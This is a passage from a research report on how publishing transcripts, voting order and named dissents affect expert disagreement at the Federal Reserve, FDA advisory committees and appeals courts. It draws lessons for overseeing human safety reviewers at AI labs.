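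Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, similarly observed that a young president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more mildly. The study covers the four years on either side of the change and the 19 members serving when it happened. It uses software to identify the topics each person talked about and separates the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the policy discussion, in which they react to the chair's proposal.

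The table gives the change for newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | No clear change |
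| Predicted chance of not dissenting from the chair | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared harder and argued less. They brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, but in the policy discussion they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to fewer topics. Hansen and colleagues call the first effect discipline and treat the second as conformity. An overseer loses information when people ask fewer questions, as well as when they dissent less, because a colleague with doubts will often ask a question before stating an objection.

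The direct evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on participation. The figure of 3.5% comes from a statistical model that predicts dissent from the topics a person raised. When Hansen and colleagues instead used dissents that a researcher had identified by reading the transcripts, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. When they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40, the original effect was similar in size but no longer significant. They also ran a placebo test, treating October 1990 as the date of the change, and found almost no effects, so the main results probably don't reflect trends that were already under way.

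It is harder to say whether the committee became better informed, because newcomers could influence its discussions without being right. Hansen and colleagues found that the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what Greenspan and others discussed at the next meeting, and they concluded that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how publication affected the accuracy of members' recommendations. In their model, publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, mainly because they held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look unbiased. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms. When members agree because they are holding back personal leanings, little useful information is lost. However, the result depends heavily on the model, because the researchers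 had to use it to infer which policy was right from the recommendations and economic data.

If this carries over to AI labs, objections might fall after publication partly because reviewers had stopped voicing fixed opinions about AI. An overseer would welcome that, but couldn't tell it apart from fear by counting objections.

Publication may also move disagreement out of the recorded meeting. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) predict that experts who must publish transcripts will settle their differences in informal meetings beforehand. They use the Federal Reserve as their example. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such meetings explain their results. The Federal Reserve's committee follows most of an open-government law that discourages the whole group from meeting informally, and the results became stronger when they left out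 the governors, whom Greenspan used to visit privately before meetings. An AI lab's safety panel has no comparable restraint. Its members may work in the same office and exchange messages all day, so they could easily agree on a position before the recorded meeting.

The Bank of England's interest-rate committee offers a compromise. Its members debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements of their positions on another. The Bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because it lets outsiders scrutinise the prepared reasoning while leaving members free to think aloud.

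### Voting order at the FDA

Experts can also influence each other when they vote one at a time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, consults panels of outside experts about difficult cases, and the panels vote in public. Until July 2007, members voted in turn. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the procedure that replaced this. All the members in favour raised their hands together, then those against, then those abstaining. After everyone had voted, each member repeated their vote aloud and could explain it. Voting machines replaced the show of hands in 2009.

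The FDA worried that early votes created momentum, especially in front of a passionate audience. It also worried that remarks during a vote could change the meaning of the question, so that the last member to speak answered a different question from the first. Separating the vote from the explanation reduced that risk, making the votes more independent and the tally easier to interpret.

A reviewer with doubts can have good reason, beyond fear of dissenting, to follow earlier votes. Suppose two of the reviewers from the earlier calculations have approved a release and a third has doubts. The third reviewer's doubt multiplies the odds of a serious problem by 4, but each approval multiplies them by about 0.47. Together, the three pieces of evidence multiply the odds by about 0.89, which lowers the chance of a problem from 5% to about 4.5%, so a reasonable reviewer might approve. The fourth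 reviewer and the regulator would then see three approvals without knowing that the third reviewer had doubts.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the FDA's switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how often panel members followed earlier votes. A run of identical votes doesn't prove that anyone followed anyone else, because the members may have read the same evidence in the same way. Simultaneous votes gave the researchers a baseline for how often members agree when nobody can react to an earlier vote.

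Newham and Midjord's model has two types of panelist. Both vote yes when their private evidence for the drug is strong enough, and more cautious panelists require stronger evidence. One type considers only that evidence and what was known about the drug beforehand. The other also considers the votes already cast, so after a run of yes votes it will vote yes on weaker private evidence. In one version of the model, these followers allow for the possibility that earlier voters were themselves following others, and in another they ignore this possibility.

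The estimates suggest that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, 9% of votes in the old procedure were actual herd votes. This share is much smaller because panelists who are willing to follow others do so only when the earlier votes conflict with their own view and outweigh it. On a standard panel of eleven, 9% is about one vote. One changed vote could easily make a panel with a single objector unanimous, and an overseer would interpret that result very differently.

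Unanimous votes became less common after the FDA adopted simultaneous voting. Urfalino and Costa found that 17 of 38 votes (45%) on six drug committees were unanimous between January 2005 and July 2007. The share fell to about 26% afterward. The new procedure may not explain the whole drop, because the FDA also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules around the same time, which may have changed who sat on the panels.

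*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority. If they had mainly followed earlier speakers, they should have been in the minority less often. The study doesn't rule out herding, because it excluded unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. But the pattern also appeared in meetings where members voted simultaneously, which suggests that the order of discussion matters by itself.

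### Names, tallies and records for a regulator

The Federal Reserve studies tested the effect of publishing named people's statements after a five-year delay. The committee's formal votes were already public, so the studies measure the added effect of publishing the discussion. The FDA's 2007 reform changed only when members learned of each other's votes, since the names, votes and discussion were public before and after it. None of these studies compared publishing names with publishing only a tally, or tested a record that only a regulator could see. The best guides to those arrangements are the models and the reasons people have for staying quiet.

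**Publishing names** lets outsiders weigh an objection by the objector's expertise and past record. The FDA rejected secret ballots for a similar reason, saying that people should be able to link each opinion to the expert who gave it. But publishing names also identifies the objector to everyone, including future employers. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this makes people prepare more carefully but speak up less, especially newcomers. The Fed's five-year delay before publication didn't prevent either effect, and an objection that old would be of little use to a regulator making a decision about a current AI model.

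Publishing a vote tally without names protects reviewers who fear their boss, but it does nothing about reviewers who want the release to go ahead for personal gain. Urfalino and Costa take this distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A secret vote frees a doctor who hopes for more work from a drug company from the pressure to please it, but a doctor who owns shares in the company still profits from approval. Staff at an AI lab can be in both positions, since the company controls their careers and may also pay them in shares.

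A tally also reveals how everyone voted when the vote is unanimous, which Urfalino and Costa point out would have happened on FDA panels about half the time. This is less serious for objectors, because a unanimous approval exposes only people who agreed with management. If the vote is split, though, colleagues may still guess who objected on a small panel.

**Showing the record only to a regulator** keeps it from the press, competitors and future employers, but objecting can still harm a reviewer if managers compile the record. The dissenters in Howes et al.'s study lost influence among colleagues who had watched them dissent, which keeping the vote from the public would not have prevented. Managers who want the regulator to think them competent would also have the same reason to present a united front as Visser and Swank's experts. A reviewer would be safer sending the objection straight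 to the regulator, though a manager might still recognise its author from the regulator's questions.

Unlike the employer in Prat's model, a regulator can keep objections and compare them with later incidents. If reviewers expect this, a correct warning can earn them credit even when their managers ignored it. The regulator would also need to count warnings that no incident followed, or it would reward reviewers who object to everything.

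## Split votes on FDA advisory committees and what followed

The FDA's advisory committees have left a long public record of experts disagreeing about risky products before they go on sale. FDA officials decide whether to follow a committee's vote, and doctors and patients later find out how well the medicine works. A committee is like a safety advisory group at an AI lab, and the FDA officials are like the lab's executives. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA doesn't sell the product, so its officials have less reason than a lab's executives to want a yes vote.

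### What a committee votes on

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The agency decides on many products without consulting them. It tends to call a meeting when the evidence is hard to judge, for instance because trials conflict or patients have no other treatment.

*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 meetings about drugs, with a median of 15 voting members. Temporary members, who join a particular meeting for their expertise, filled half the seats. Most members are doctors or scientists, and a few represent patients or consumers. These representatives often have ties to groups that drug companies fund, as Millman (2026) reports in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees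 Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups*.

Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's own scientists each prepare briefing material for the members. At the meeting, which usually lasts a day, both sides present their case and take questions, and members of the public can speak briefly. The members then discuss questions that the FDA wrote in advance. They vote at the same time and explain their votes afterwards. The FDA publishes minutes and a verbatim transcript, so when a member votes no and gives reasons, the dissent is on record. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

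A vote tally is hard to interpret without the exact question the committee was asked. The FDA may ask whether the trials provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, or whether approval should wait for another trial. A member who thinks a drug probably works could still vote no on the first question.

The tally also doesn't show how sure the members were. When a committee backed a liver drug from the company Mallinckrodt by 8 votes to 7, the cardiologist Paul Ridker voted yes and added "but barely", according to Endpoints News' *Despite safety, efficacy concerns, FDA AdCom narrowly recommends Mallinckrodt drug*. If he had voted no, the recommendation would have been reversed.

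Even a unanimous vote can conceal serious doubts. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, examined transcripts from 11 committees that considered 89 drugs and devices between 1998 and 2005. Members often criticised the evidence severely and then voted for approval, and some described pressure to conform. Others attached conditions to their yes votes, most of which the FDA didn't impose. Two-thirds of the drugs these committees recommended had unanimous support. Members still voted one after another in those years, which probably explains some of the agreement. But an overseer who read only the tallies would have missed the doubts in the transcripts.

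### How often the agency follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA later did. The FDA's action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of those cases the FDA was more restrictive, usually because it didn't approve a product the committee had supported.

Many of these refusals only delayed approval. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than its advisers 62 times and more lenient 21 times. Of the 62 stricter decisions, 48 concerned new products, and 29 of those products later won approval.

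The pattern was different for products already on sale. Committees voted on a safety action, such as a new warning or a withdrawal, at 27 meetings, and after 12 of them the FDA did not take a recommended action within a year. An AI regulator should probably expect something similar, since restricting a model that customers already use is harder than delaying its release.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when the committee was divided. They found no association between the FDA's departures and members' conflicts of interest, statements by public speakers or media coverage. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, reports that the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of those backed by only a majority. The FDA therefore departed from divided committees about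 seven times as often as from unanimous ones.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of drug committees between 2010 and 2021. By November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes the researchers could compare, or 88%. This seems at first to contradict the earlier finding that the FDA is stricter than its advisers, but for new drugs the results depended heavily on when the researchers checked.

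| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often. It later approved more drugs from both groups, so its rate of agreement rose for positive votes and fell for negative ones. Zhang and colleagues looked only one year ahead, which explains much of the difference between the two studies.

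For drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A company can run another trial in 700 days, so an approval that follows a negative vote doesn't necessarily overrule the committee. But the FDA rarely asked committees to look at the new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, six of which had first received a negative vote. The committees supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved them.

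Some approvals clearly overruled the advisers. Committees voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs olaparib and selinexor until results from further trials were available, but the FDA approved both without waiting. The vote on selinexor was 8 to 5.

The high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade officials, may predict what officials were going to do anyway, or may sit on committees that the FDA has organised to favour the decision it wants. The health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter saw the uneven treatment of positive and negative votes as a sign that the FDA had been looking for reasons to approve drugs (Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). She thought this might be acceptable if it reflected the public's wish for quick access, but worrying if it reflected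 the industry's influence. If an AI lab followed its safety group 88% of the time, an overseer would be just as unsure whether the group had influenced the lab's decisions.

### What a narrow vote predicts

It would be more useful to know whether a drug approved after a 7–6 vote is more likely to harm patients than one approved after a 13–0 vote. Zhang and Daval and their colleagues did not study what happened after the FDA's decision, and there seems to be no large study that sorts approved drugs by vote margin and counts later warnings, withdrawals and failed trials.

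The nearest evidence concerns disagreement among the FDA's own staff. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) examined 174 new treatments approved between 2011 and 2015. The FDA's reviewers had disagreed about 42 of them, for example over whether to approve the drug, how safe it was or which patients should get it. The study looked for later safety actions, meaning new or stronger warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals for safety reasons.

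The FDA later took a safety action on 38% of the drugs that reviewers had disagreed about, compared with 62% of the others. Disagreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, so an outsider who learned of a dispute should have halved their estimate of the odds of a later safety action.

Eadie and colleagues' explanation is that the disagreements led the FDA to act early. About 48% of the disputed drugs carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, at approval, compared with 31% of the others. If the FDA puts a warning on the label at the start because of reviewers' doubts, it has less reason to add one later.

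A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose committees split over 100 drugs, 30 of which have a serious hidden danger, and unanimously support another 100, 10 of which do. The split votes make officials look harder, so they catch 25 of the 30 dangers before approval and either reject the drug or add a warning. They catch only 2 of the 10 in the other group. After approval, unexpected dangers emerge in five of the disputed drugs and eight of the undisputed ones. Someone who counted only these later discoveries would conclude that a split vote was a good sign, even though three times as many of the disputed drugs had a serious danger.

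An overseer who wants to learn from objections at an AI lab would therefore need to record what management did about each one. If a lab strengthened a safeguard after an objection and nothing went wrong, the objector may well have been right.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the record of committees as a whole before and after they switched to simultaneous voting in 2007, using new drugs that they had recommended and the FDA had approved. Of the 70 drugs reviewed under the old procedure, companies or the FDA later withdrew 6 from the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of the 145 reviewed under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old procedure later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under the new one.

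Unanimous votes also became rarer, so more open disagreement coincided with fewer later boxed warnings and withdrawals, though only the drop in boxed warnings remained significant after statistical adjustment. This is encouraging, but the study has no comparison group of committees that kept the old procedure, and the tighter conflict-of-interest rules may again explain part of the difference. The study also doesn't compare drugs that had split votes with drugs that had unanimous ones.

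That comparison would have a selection problem, because the FDA chooses which drugs to send to a committee. In an earlier study, described in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade* (Craven, 2022), Daval found that 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 had gone to a committee, compared with 6% in 2021. Daval called on the FDA to publish criteria for its choices. If officials were referring only the hardest cases by 2021, a split vote that year would mean something different from one in 2011. The comparison would also leave out drugs the FDA rejects, because nobody can observe how they would have performed on the market.

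Split votes and later trouble could also share a cause, a problem researchers call confounding. For example, a trial with few patients leaves experts more to argue about and is more likely to miss a rare side effect. Split votes could then predict trouble even if the voters noticed nothing beyond what the trial's size already revealed. A split would still be a useful warning, but an overseer who already knew the trial was small would learn little from it. To find out how much the votes add, researchers would have to compare drugs with similar evidence but different votes, and with so few meetings a year they might not find enough of them.

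### Makena, Aduhelm and eteplirsen

Three well-known disputes show what can follow a negative or divided vote. They aren't typical. When the FDA disagrees with its advisers, it is usually stricter than they are, but approvals against a committee's advice attract far more attention. All three disputes involve accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement it considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

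**Makena**, an injection to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that the confirmatory trial found no meaningful reduction in premature births and no benefit for newborns. In October 2019 a committee voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug. The trade press headline of *Makena Withdrawal Dilemma* (Sutter, 2019) described the split as offering the agency "no clear direction".

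Five of the six obstetrician-gynaecologists on the committee were on the losing side, voting to keep Makena on the market. Its maker, Covis, later stressed this, according to Roll Call's *FDA advisory committee votes to pull drug for premature births* (2022). The other ten members must therefore have voted 8 to 2 for withdrawal. An overseer who gave extra weight to expertise would have had to decide which kind of expertise to favour. Obstetricians know the patients and the lack of alternatives, but a statistician may be the better judge of a failed trial.

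The issue came back to a committee in October 2022. Covis argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled too few of the women at highest risk, and a committee member replied that the company could have foreseen this when it designed the study. FDA officials cited further studies of the drug. BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis’ Makena from the Market* reports that the committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal after nearly three days. The FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. The FDA thus came to agree with the narrow majority of 2019, but the drug stayed available for more than three years after that vote.

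**Aduhelm**, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, had much less support. In November 2020 a committee considered two large trials with conflicting results. The central question was whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug removed amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. It had not asked the committee whether removing plaques was enough to justify approval.

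Three committee members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study of FDA votes. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to examine contacts between Biogen and FDA staff, and two House committees ran their own investigation. Outsiders could interpret these resignations more easily than most departures from AI labs, because the vote and the members' reasons were on the public record.

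The FDA also published a detailed answer to the committee members' concerns, which it rarely does after overruling a committee. Daval's earlier study called this "response and rebuttal" a prototype for future cases. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm to concentrate on other Alzheimer's drugs. That was a business decision, so it doesn't settle whether the committee was right.

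The vote on **eteplirsen**, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was closer, and the dispute inside the agency was sharper. In April 2016 the committee voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8 to 5 against accelerated approval, according to BioWorld. One member said afterwards that he had meant to vote for accelerated approval, which would have made the second vote 7 to 6. The FDA approved the drug that September, after a public outcry and a long internal debate.

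The public can follow that debate because the FDA published the internal memos with the approval file. Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen against the advice of the scientists who reviewed it. Ellis Unger, a senior official in the centre, appealed in writing. The agency's scientific dispute board reviewed the appeal, and Commissioner Robert Califf let Woodcock's decision stand.

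The memos give outsiders much more than the committee's tally. They identify the objector and the objector's position and show what the dispute was about. Both sides accepted that eteplirsen slightly increased dystrophin, the protein that patients lack, but disagreed about whether such a small increase was reasonably likely to help anyone. An outside scientist could use the memos to judge the argument or work out which experiment would settle it. But the FDA published them only when it approved the drug, so nobody outside the agency could use them to influence the decision.

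### Whether to keep the vote

FDA officials argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the agency must continue to approve drugs when scientists disagree, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Defends Approvals After Divided Advisory Committee Votes In JAMA*. Their argument is partly reasonable. If every split vote blocked approval, a few cautious members could keep a useful drug from dying patients, and the agency would have handed its decision to people who aren't accountable for the result. But the argument is more convincing when officials explain why they sided with one group of experts, and Daval's earlier study found that they seldom did.

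After Aduhelm, the agency's leaders disagreed about whether committees should vote at all. Califf, who returned as commissioner in 2022, wanted meetings to focus less on the vote and more on a full discussion. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that two senior officials publicly opposed this. Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, said voting obliges members to explain their answer. Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer centre, said that companies tend to hear what they want to hear in review meetings, and that a vote makes the outcome clear.

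Most committee members want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of the 30 current and former members interviewed in 2024 gave voting the highest possible score for importance. The consultancy 3D Communications surveyed more than 400 members, and 95% wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of products. Members may overrate their own votes, so these figures are weaker support for keeping votes than Pazdur's argument.

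Califf had a point, since a yes-or-no vote can't distinguish Ridker's "but barely" from an enthusiastic yes. But a decision-maker can more easily summarise a discussion favourably when there was no vote. If an AI lab's safety group discussed a release without voting, executives could believe in good faith that the group had supported it. Taking a vote and then asking each member for reasons, as the FDA does, guards against this and keeps the detail Califf wanted.

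### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said the agency wanted to stop holding them for individual drugs, calling them "redundant" and a burden on regulators and companies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*. The agency would instead publish the letters it sends companies to explain rejections.

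Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that rejection letters are not equivalent to committee meetings. He is quoted in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* as pointing out that a letter explains a decision already made, whereas a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. Rejection letters also can't reveal doubts about drugs the FDA approves, and those doubts matter most for safety.

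The FDA went against its advisory committees' votes in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven cases are too few to establish a change of policy. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more such decisions in seven cases would happen about 9% of the time.

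No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* quotes consultants who blamed the gap on staff shortages, leadership changes and stricter limits on experts with ties to industry. Meanwhile, Commissioner Marty Makary held meetings of hand-picked "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone therapy for menopause. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether these panels could lawfully replace advisory committees.

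The selection of committee members changed as well. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports that, according to three agency officials, the White House now had to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. If politicians choose members for their known opinions, the committee's votes will mostly reflect the views of those politicians.

In July 2026, the FDA asked a committee whether specialised pharmacies should be allowed to make certain peptides, unapproved products popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Some members promoted such products (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest the week before the meeting (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). Narrow majorities supported four peptides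 that the FDA had restricted three years earlier over safety, although nobody had tested them rigorously for the proposed uses (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). With a few different members, the same evidence could have produced the opposite recommendation. The staff's concerns were more useful to an outsider than the vote count because they gave a reason to doubt it.

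A different committee met six days later to consider deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients. It voted 9 to 3 that the company had not provided substantial evidence of effectiveness. Members were concerned that Capricor had changed how it measured the results of its main trial, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026). The FDA rejected the therapy in November.

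The FDA also accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*), and it might have rejected the therapy on that ground even if the committee had voted the other way. A study that compared votes with decisions would still count this as a case of the FDA following its advisers.

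## Published dissents in courts and central banks

FDA committees seldom consider the same drug twice, so there is rarely a second decision to compare with a split vote. Appeals courts and central banks, however, routinely publish disagreements under the dissenters' names, and the same question may come up for review again. Researchers can check whether a dissent makes another review more likely, and whether later decisions move toward the dissenter's position.

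### How a dissent reaches the Supreme Court

Three judges normally hear an appeal in the US federal courts. A judge who disagrees with the result can publish a dissenting opinion alongside the majority's. The majority still decides the case, but the losing side can file a petition for certiorari to ask the Supreme Court to review it. The justices can refuse for any reason and seldom explain why.

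*Certiorari and the Supreme Court Agenda* (Smith, 2001) describes how the US Supreme Court's justices choose which cases to hear. The Chief Justice circulates a list of petitions to discuss, and the other justices can add to it. They might discuss 15 to 30 of every hundred petitions, and they refuse the rest without a recorded vote. The court grants a discussed petition if four of the nine justices support it. In the 1981 to 1987 terms, it granted 6.2% of petitions from people who paid the filing fee and 0.59% of those from people too poor to pay it.

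With more than 5,000 cases arriving each term, the justices couldn't study every petition closely. In 1963, the political scientist Joseph Tanenhaus and his colleagues proposed that the justices looked for cues, easily spotted features that marked a petition as worth a careful read. The researchers tested four: the federal government as a party, a civil liberties issue, an economic issue, and dissension in the courts or agencies that had already handled the case. Their data supported all but the economic cue.

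A dissent is a good cue because it is easy to find. The clerks who summarise petitions for the justices note whether there was one, and the losing side's lawyers have good reason to build their petition around it. The dissenting judge, who has no client to please, has already written out the case against the ruling.

### Tests of cue theory

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, compared a random sample of 705 petitions that the Supreme Court denied with all 650 that it granted from the appeals courts in the 1986 to 1993 terms. After weighting the sample to match the true proportions, they estimated the chance of review at 9.0% when an appeals judge had dissented and 1.7% when none had. Review was about five times as likely after a dissent, but the court still denied more than 90% of those petitions.

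State supreme courts choose cases in a similar way. Flango (1987), in *Case Selection in the Georgia and Illinois Supreme Courts*, examined about 2,400 petitions from 1978 to 1981. The table shows the share each court agreed to hear.

| What the appeals court had done | Illinois, unanimous | Illinois, with a dissent | Georgia, unanimous | Georgia, with a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld the trial court | 5% | 36% | 10% | 35% |
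| Reversed the trial court | 22% | 53% | 24% | 32% |

In proportion, a dissent made the most difference when the appeals court had upheld the trial court. Without one, every judge who had seen the case agreed about the result. When the appeals court had reversed the trial court, the supreme court already knew that judges disagreed, so a dissent was less of a surprise. (Georgia had only 34 petitions that combined a reversal with a dissent, so the 32% is a rough figure.)

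Cues were much worse at predicting the outcomes of individual petitions. Together they explained about 14% of the variation in Illinois and 6% in Georgia. Flango's statistical model classified 86% of petitions correctly in Illinois and 84% in Georgia, but predicting a refusal every time would have done about as well, because both courts refused nearly 85% of petitions.

Other tests of dissent as a cue have given mixed results. Flango mentions a 1972 study in which the federal government's presence as the petitioner was the only cue that mattered. SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* describes a more recent analysis of petitions from the federal appeals courts between 2003 and 2015. Petitions were 3.9 percentage points more likely to succeed if an appeals judge had dissented. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court granted about 6.6% of these petitions, counting cases it sent straight back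 to the lower court. The difference is therefore substantial, but well short of fivefold.

Epstein and colleagues didn't adjust for other features of the cases, which can matter a lot. Between 2003 and 2018, Australia's High Court agreed to hear 38% of cases in which a lower-court judge had dissented and 10% of those without a dissent. Adjusting for year, subject, state and the size of the lower court's panel narrowed the gap to about 23% versus 11%.

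### Whether the dissent causes the review

Hard cases attract both dissents and Supreme Court review, so the two would be partly linked even if the justices ignored dissents. For example, the Court's rules list a conflict between appeals courts as a reason to hear a case, and a judge is presumably more likely to dissent when another appeals court has ruled the other way. The Court might have taken such a case even without the dissent.

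Some direct evidence indicates that dissents cause higher courts to review cases. Flango notes that some state supreme courts reviewed every case in which an appeals judge had dissented, so a single judge there could trigger a review. Where judges choose which cases to review, their own accounts provide evidence. Michael Kirby, a former justice of Australia's High Court, wrote that a dissent in the court below "will attract immediate attention".

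US appeals courts assign judges to panels by chance, but researchers would need an enormous sample to use this to test whether dissents make review more likely. In Epstein and colleagues' sample, 8.6% of published decisions had a dissent when presidents of both parties had appointed members of the panel, compared with 6.5% when one party's presidents had appointed all three. If each dissent raised the chance of review by seven percentage points, mixed panels would lead to only about 0.15 more reviews per hundred petitions. Mixed panels may also reach different decisions, in which case a difference in review rates couldn't be attributed to dissents alone.

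Review doesn't show that the dissenter was right, either. Sometimes the next court agrees with the dissenter, as it did in the appeal of George Pell, an Australian cardinal convicted of child sexual abuse. An appeals court upheld the conviction by two votes to one. The dissenter, Mark Weinberg, was a specialist in criminal law and a former chief federal prosecutor, while the other two judges had much less experience of criminal trials. In 2020 the High Court unanimously quashed the conviction and agreed with Weinberg's reasoning. The case was so prominent that the High Court might have heard it without a dissent. But because the appeals judges had signed their opinions, anyone could see that the specialist had dissented and read his reasons.

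### What a dissent costs a judge

Federal judges have their jobs for life, so they can dissent without fear of dismissal. Epstein and colleagues argue that judges still have a "dissent aversion" and sometimes vote with a majority they disagree with. A dissent takes time to write. It also makes work for the author of the majority opinion, who has to answer it and may be less cooperative in later cases.

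Longer majority opinions reflect the extra work. In a sample of 1,025 published appeals decisions from 1989 to 1991, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there wasn't. The difference was about the same after the researchers allowed for the court, its workload and whether it had reversed the lower court. Dissenters seemed to gain little influence. Later opinions from the same court never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in the sample.

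A hypothetical example from the paper shows how much disagreement this could hide. Suppose a court hears cases in three-judge panels, and Republican presidents appointed five of its judges and Democratic presidents seven. Judges appointed by different parties disagree in 40% of cases, but an outvoted judge publishes a dissent only a quarter of the time. Judges would then disagree in about 32 of every 100 cases and publish a dissent in about 8. That published rate matches the one in the sample, but many other combinations of disagreement and reluctance to dissent would produce it too.

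Workload also affects the number of dissents. Between 1990 and 2006, a 10% heavier caseload was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower. Dissents were also rarer on courts with fewer judges, which Epstein and colleagues attributed to judges having more to lose from ill will when they sit together often. When one large court, the Fifth Circuit, split in two in the early 1980s, its dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, but they concluded that a heavier caseload explained the fall better than the smaller number of judges did. An AI lab's safety team is usually small and often works to a release date, so its members have both reasons not to write a dissent.

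A judge can also use a dissent without publishing it. If the argument is strong enough to embarrass the majority, the threat of publishing it may persuade the other judges to narrow the ruling or change their votes. Epstein and colleagues infer that published dissents are usually mistakes, written by judges whose arguments were too weak to make the threat work. Their evidence is that later courts rarely cite dissents. This is weak support, because courts have an obvious reason to cite the majority opinion, which is the law. But objections that succeed early probably do leave less trace, as when FDA reviewers' doubts led to warnings at approval. An overseer who saw only final dissents would miss the objections that had already changed a decision.

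Justices' first votes can also differ from their published ones. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of the Supreme Court's 1969 to 1985 terms, which found that at least one justice switched sides before publication in 36.6% of cases. Most of those who switched joined the majority. Presumably some had changed their minds and others had given up, but an outsider couldn't tell which from the published vote.

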